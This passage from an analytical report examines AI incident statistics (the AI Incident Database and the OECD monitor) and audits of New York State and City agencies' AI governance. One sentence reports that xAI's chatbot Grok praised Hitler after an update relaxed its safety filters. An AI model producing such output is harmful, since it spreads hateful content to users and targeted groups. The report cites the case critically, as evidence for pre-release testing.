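The other popular statistic is the number of reported AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. That is a rise of 55.4%. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi give the same counts but put the rise at 56.4%. They probably took that percentage from the previous edition of Stanford HAI's report, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025), which gives it as the rise from 2023 to 2024.

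The error hardly matters, since the count is much less precise than either percentage. Editors review submissions by hand, mostly about incidents that got attention in English-language media, and they keep adding cases to earlier years. The OECD runs a second monitor, which collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. It recorded an average of 326 incidents a month over the six months to January 2026, so its monthly average was nearly as high as the first database's total for all of 2025. Both counts are rising steeply, so the increase in reports is real, but nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

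Reported incidents can also rise while AI becomes safer to use. If uses doubled in a year when incidents rose by 55%, incidents per use would have fallen by about 22%. Reuel points out that greater public awareness would also raise the count.

The incident count is also a poor test of company controls because many incidents have nothing to do with them. Stanford HAI describes three cases from 2025. In one, fraudsters used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to start false romances with fans. In another, scammers set up fake websites for Joann, a bankrupt fabric retailer, and no management system at Joann would have stopped them. Controls are more relevant to the third case, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters. Required testing before release might have caught the problem. To evaluate controls, researchers would need to separate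 cases like Grok's from the frauds, then find out which controls each company had at the time.

### How New York's public agencies govern their own AI

Surveys and breach studies mostly rely on what organisations report about themselves, but public auditors can inspect records and interview staff. The New York State Comptroller's office, which criticised New York City's enforcement of its hiring law, has also examined how public agencies manage their own AI.

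GovTech's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* describes an audit of the state's AI policy and four of its agencies, covering January 2019 to November 2024. The eight-page policy had two sentences on managing bias and referred agencies to federal documents for details. The state had no inventory of the AI it was using. None of the four agencies regularly checked whether its systems were accurate and unbiased.

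The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from the policy, although the state's technology office had determined that the policy applied. New York City's employers can avoid the hiring law in much the same way. The corrections department used AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls under a vendor contract that did not address bias that could lead to unfair investigations. The technology office replied that the state's first chief AI officer, appointed a month earlier, was already working on a governance framework and training.

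New York City has been slow to act on an audit of its AI governance. In 2023 the Comptroller found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches", and by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). It had written definitions and preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks. But it still had no complete inventory, no consistent standards across agencies and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Some risk assessments were voluntary, and agencies decided which tools to report. A city spokesperson said the latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which could mean better reporting, more use of AI or both.

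Some inventories outside New York are also incomplete. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a federal review of 20 US agencies, only five of which had comprehensive data on each of their uses of AI.

These audits are good evidence that agencies had not carried out basic controls, but they don't measure harm. The corrections department's software may have led to many unfair investigations or none. To find out, auditors could take a random sample of flagged and unflagged calls, have reviewers judge them without knowing which had been flagged, and compare the software's error rates by prisoners' race.

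The law now requires New York City to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate agencies' tools and create a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. As of August, the city had budgeted for six positions but announced nothing more about the office's work.
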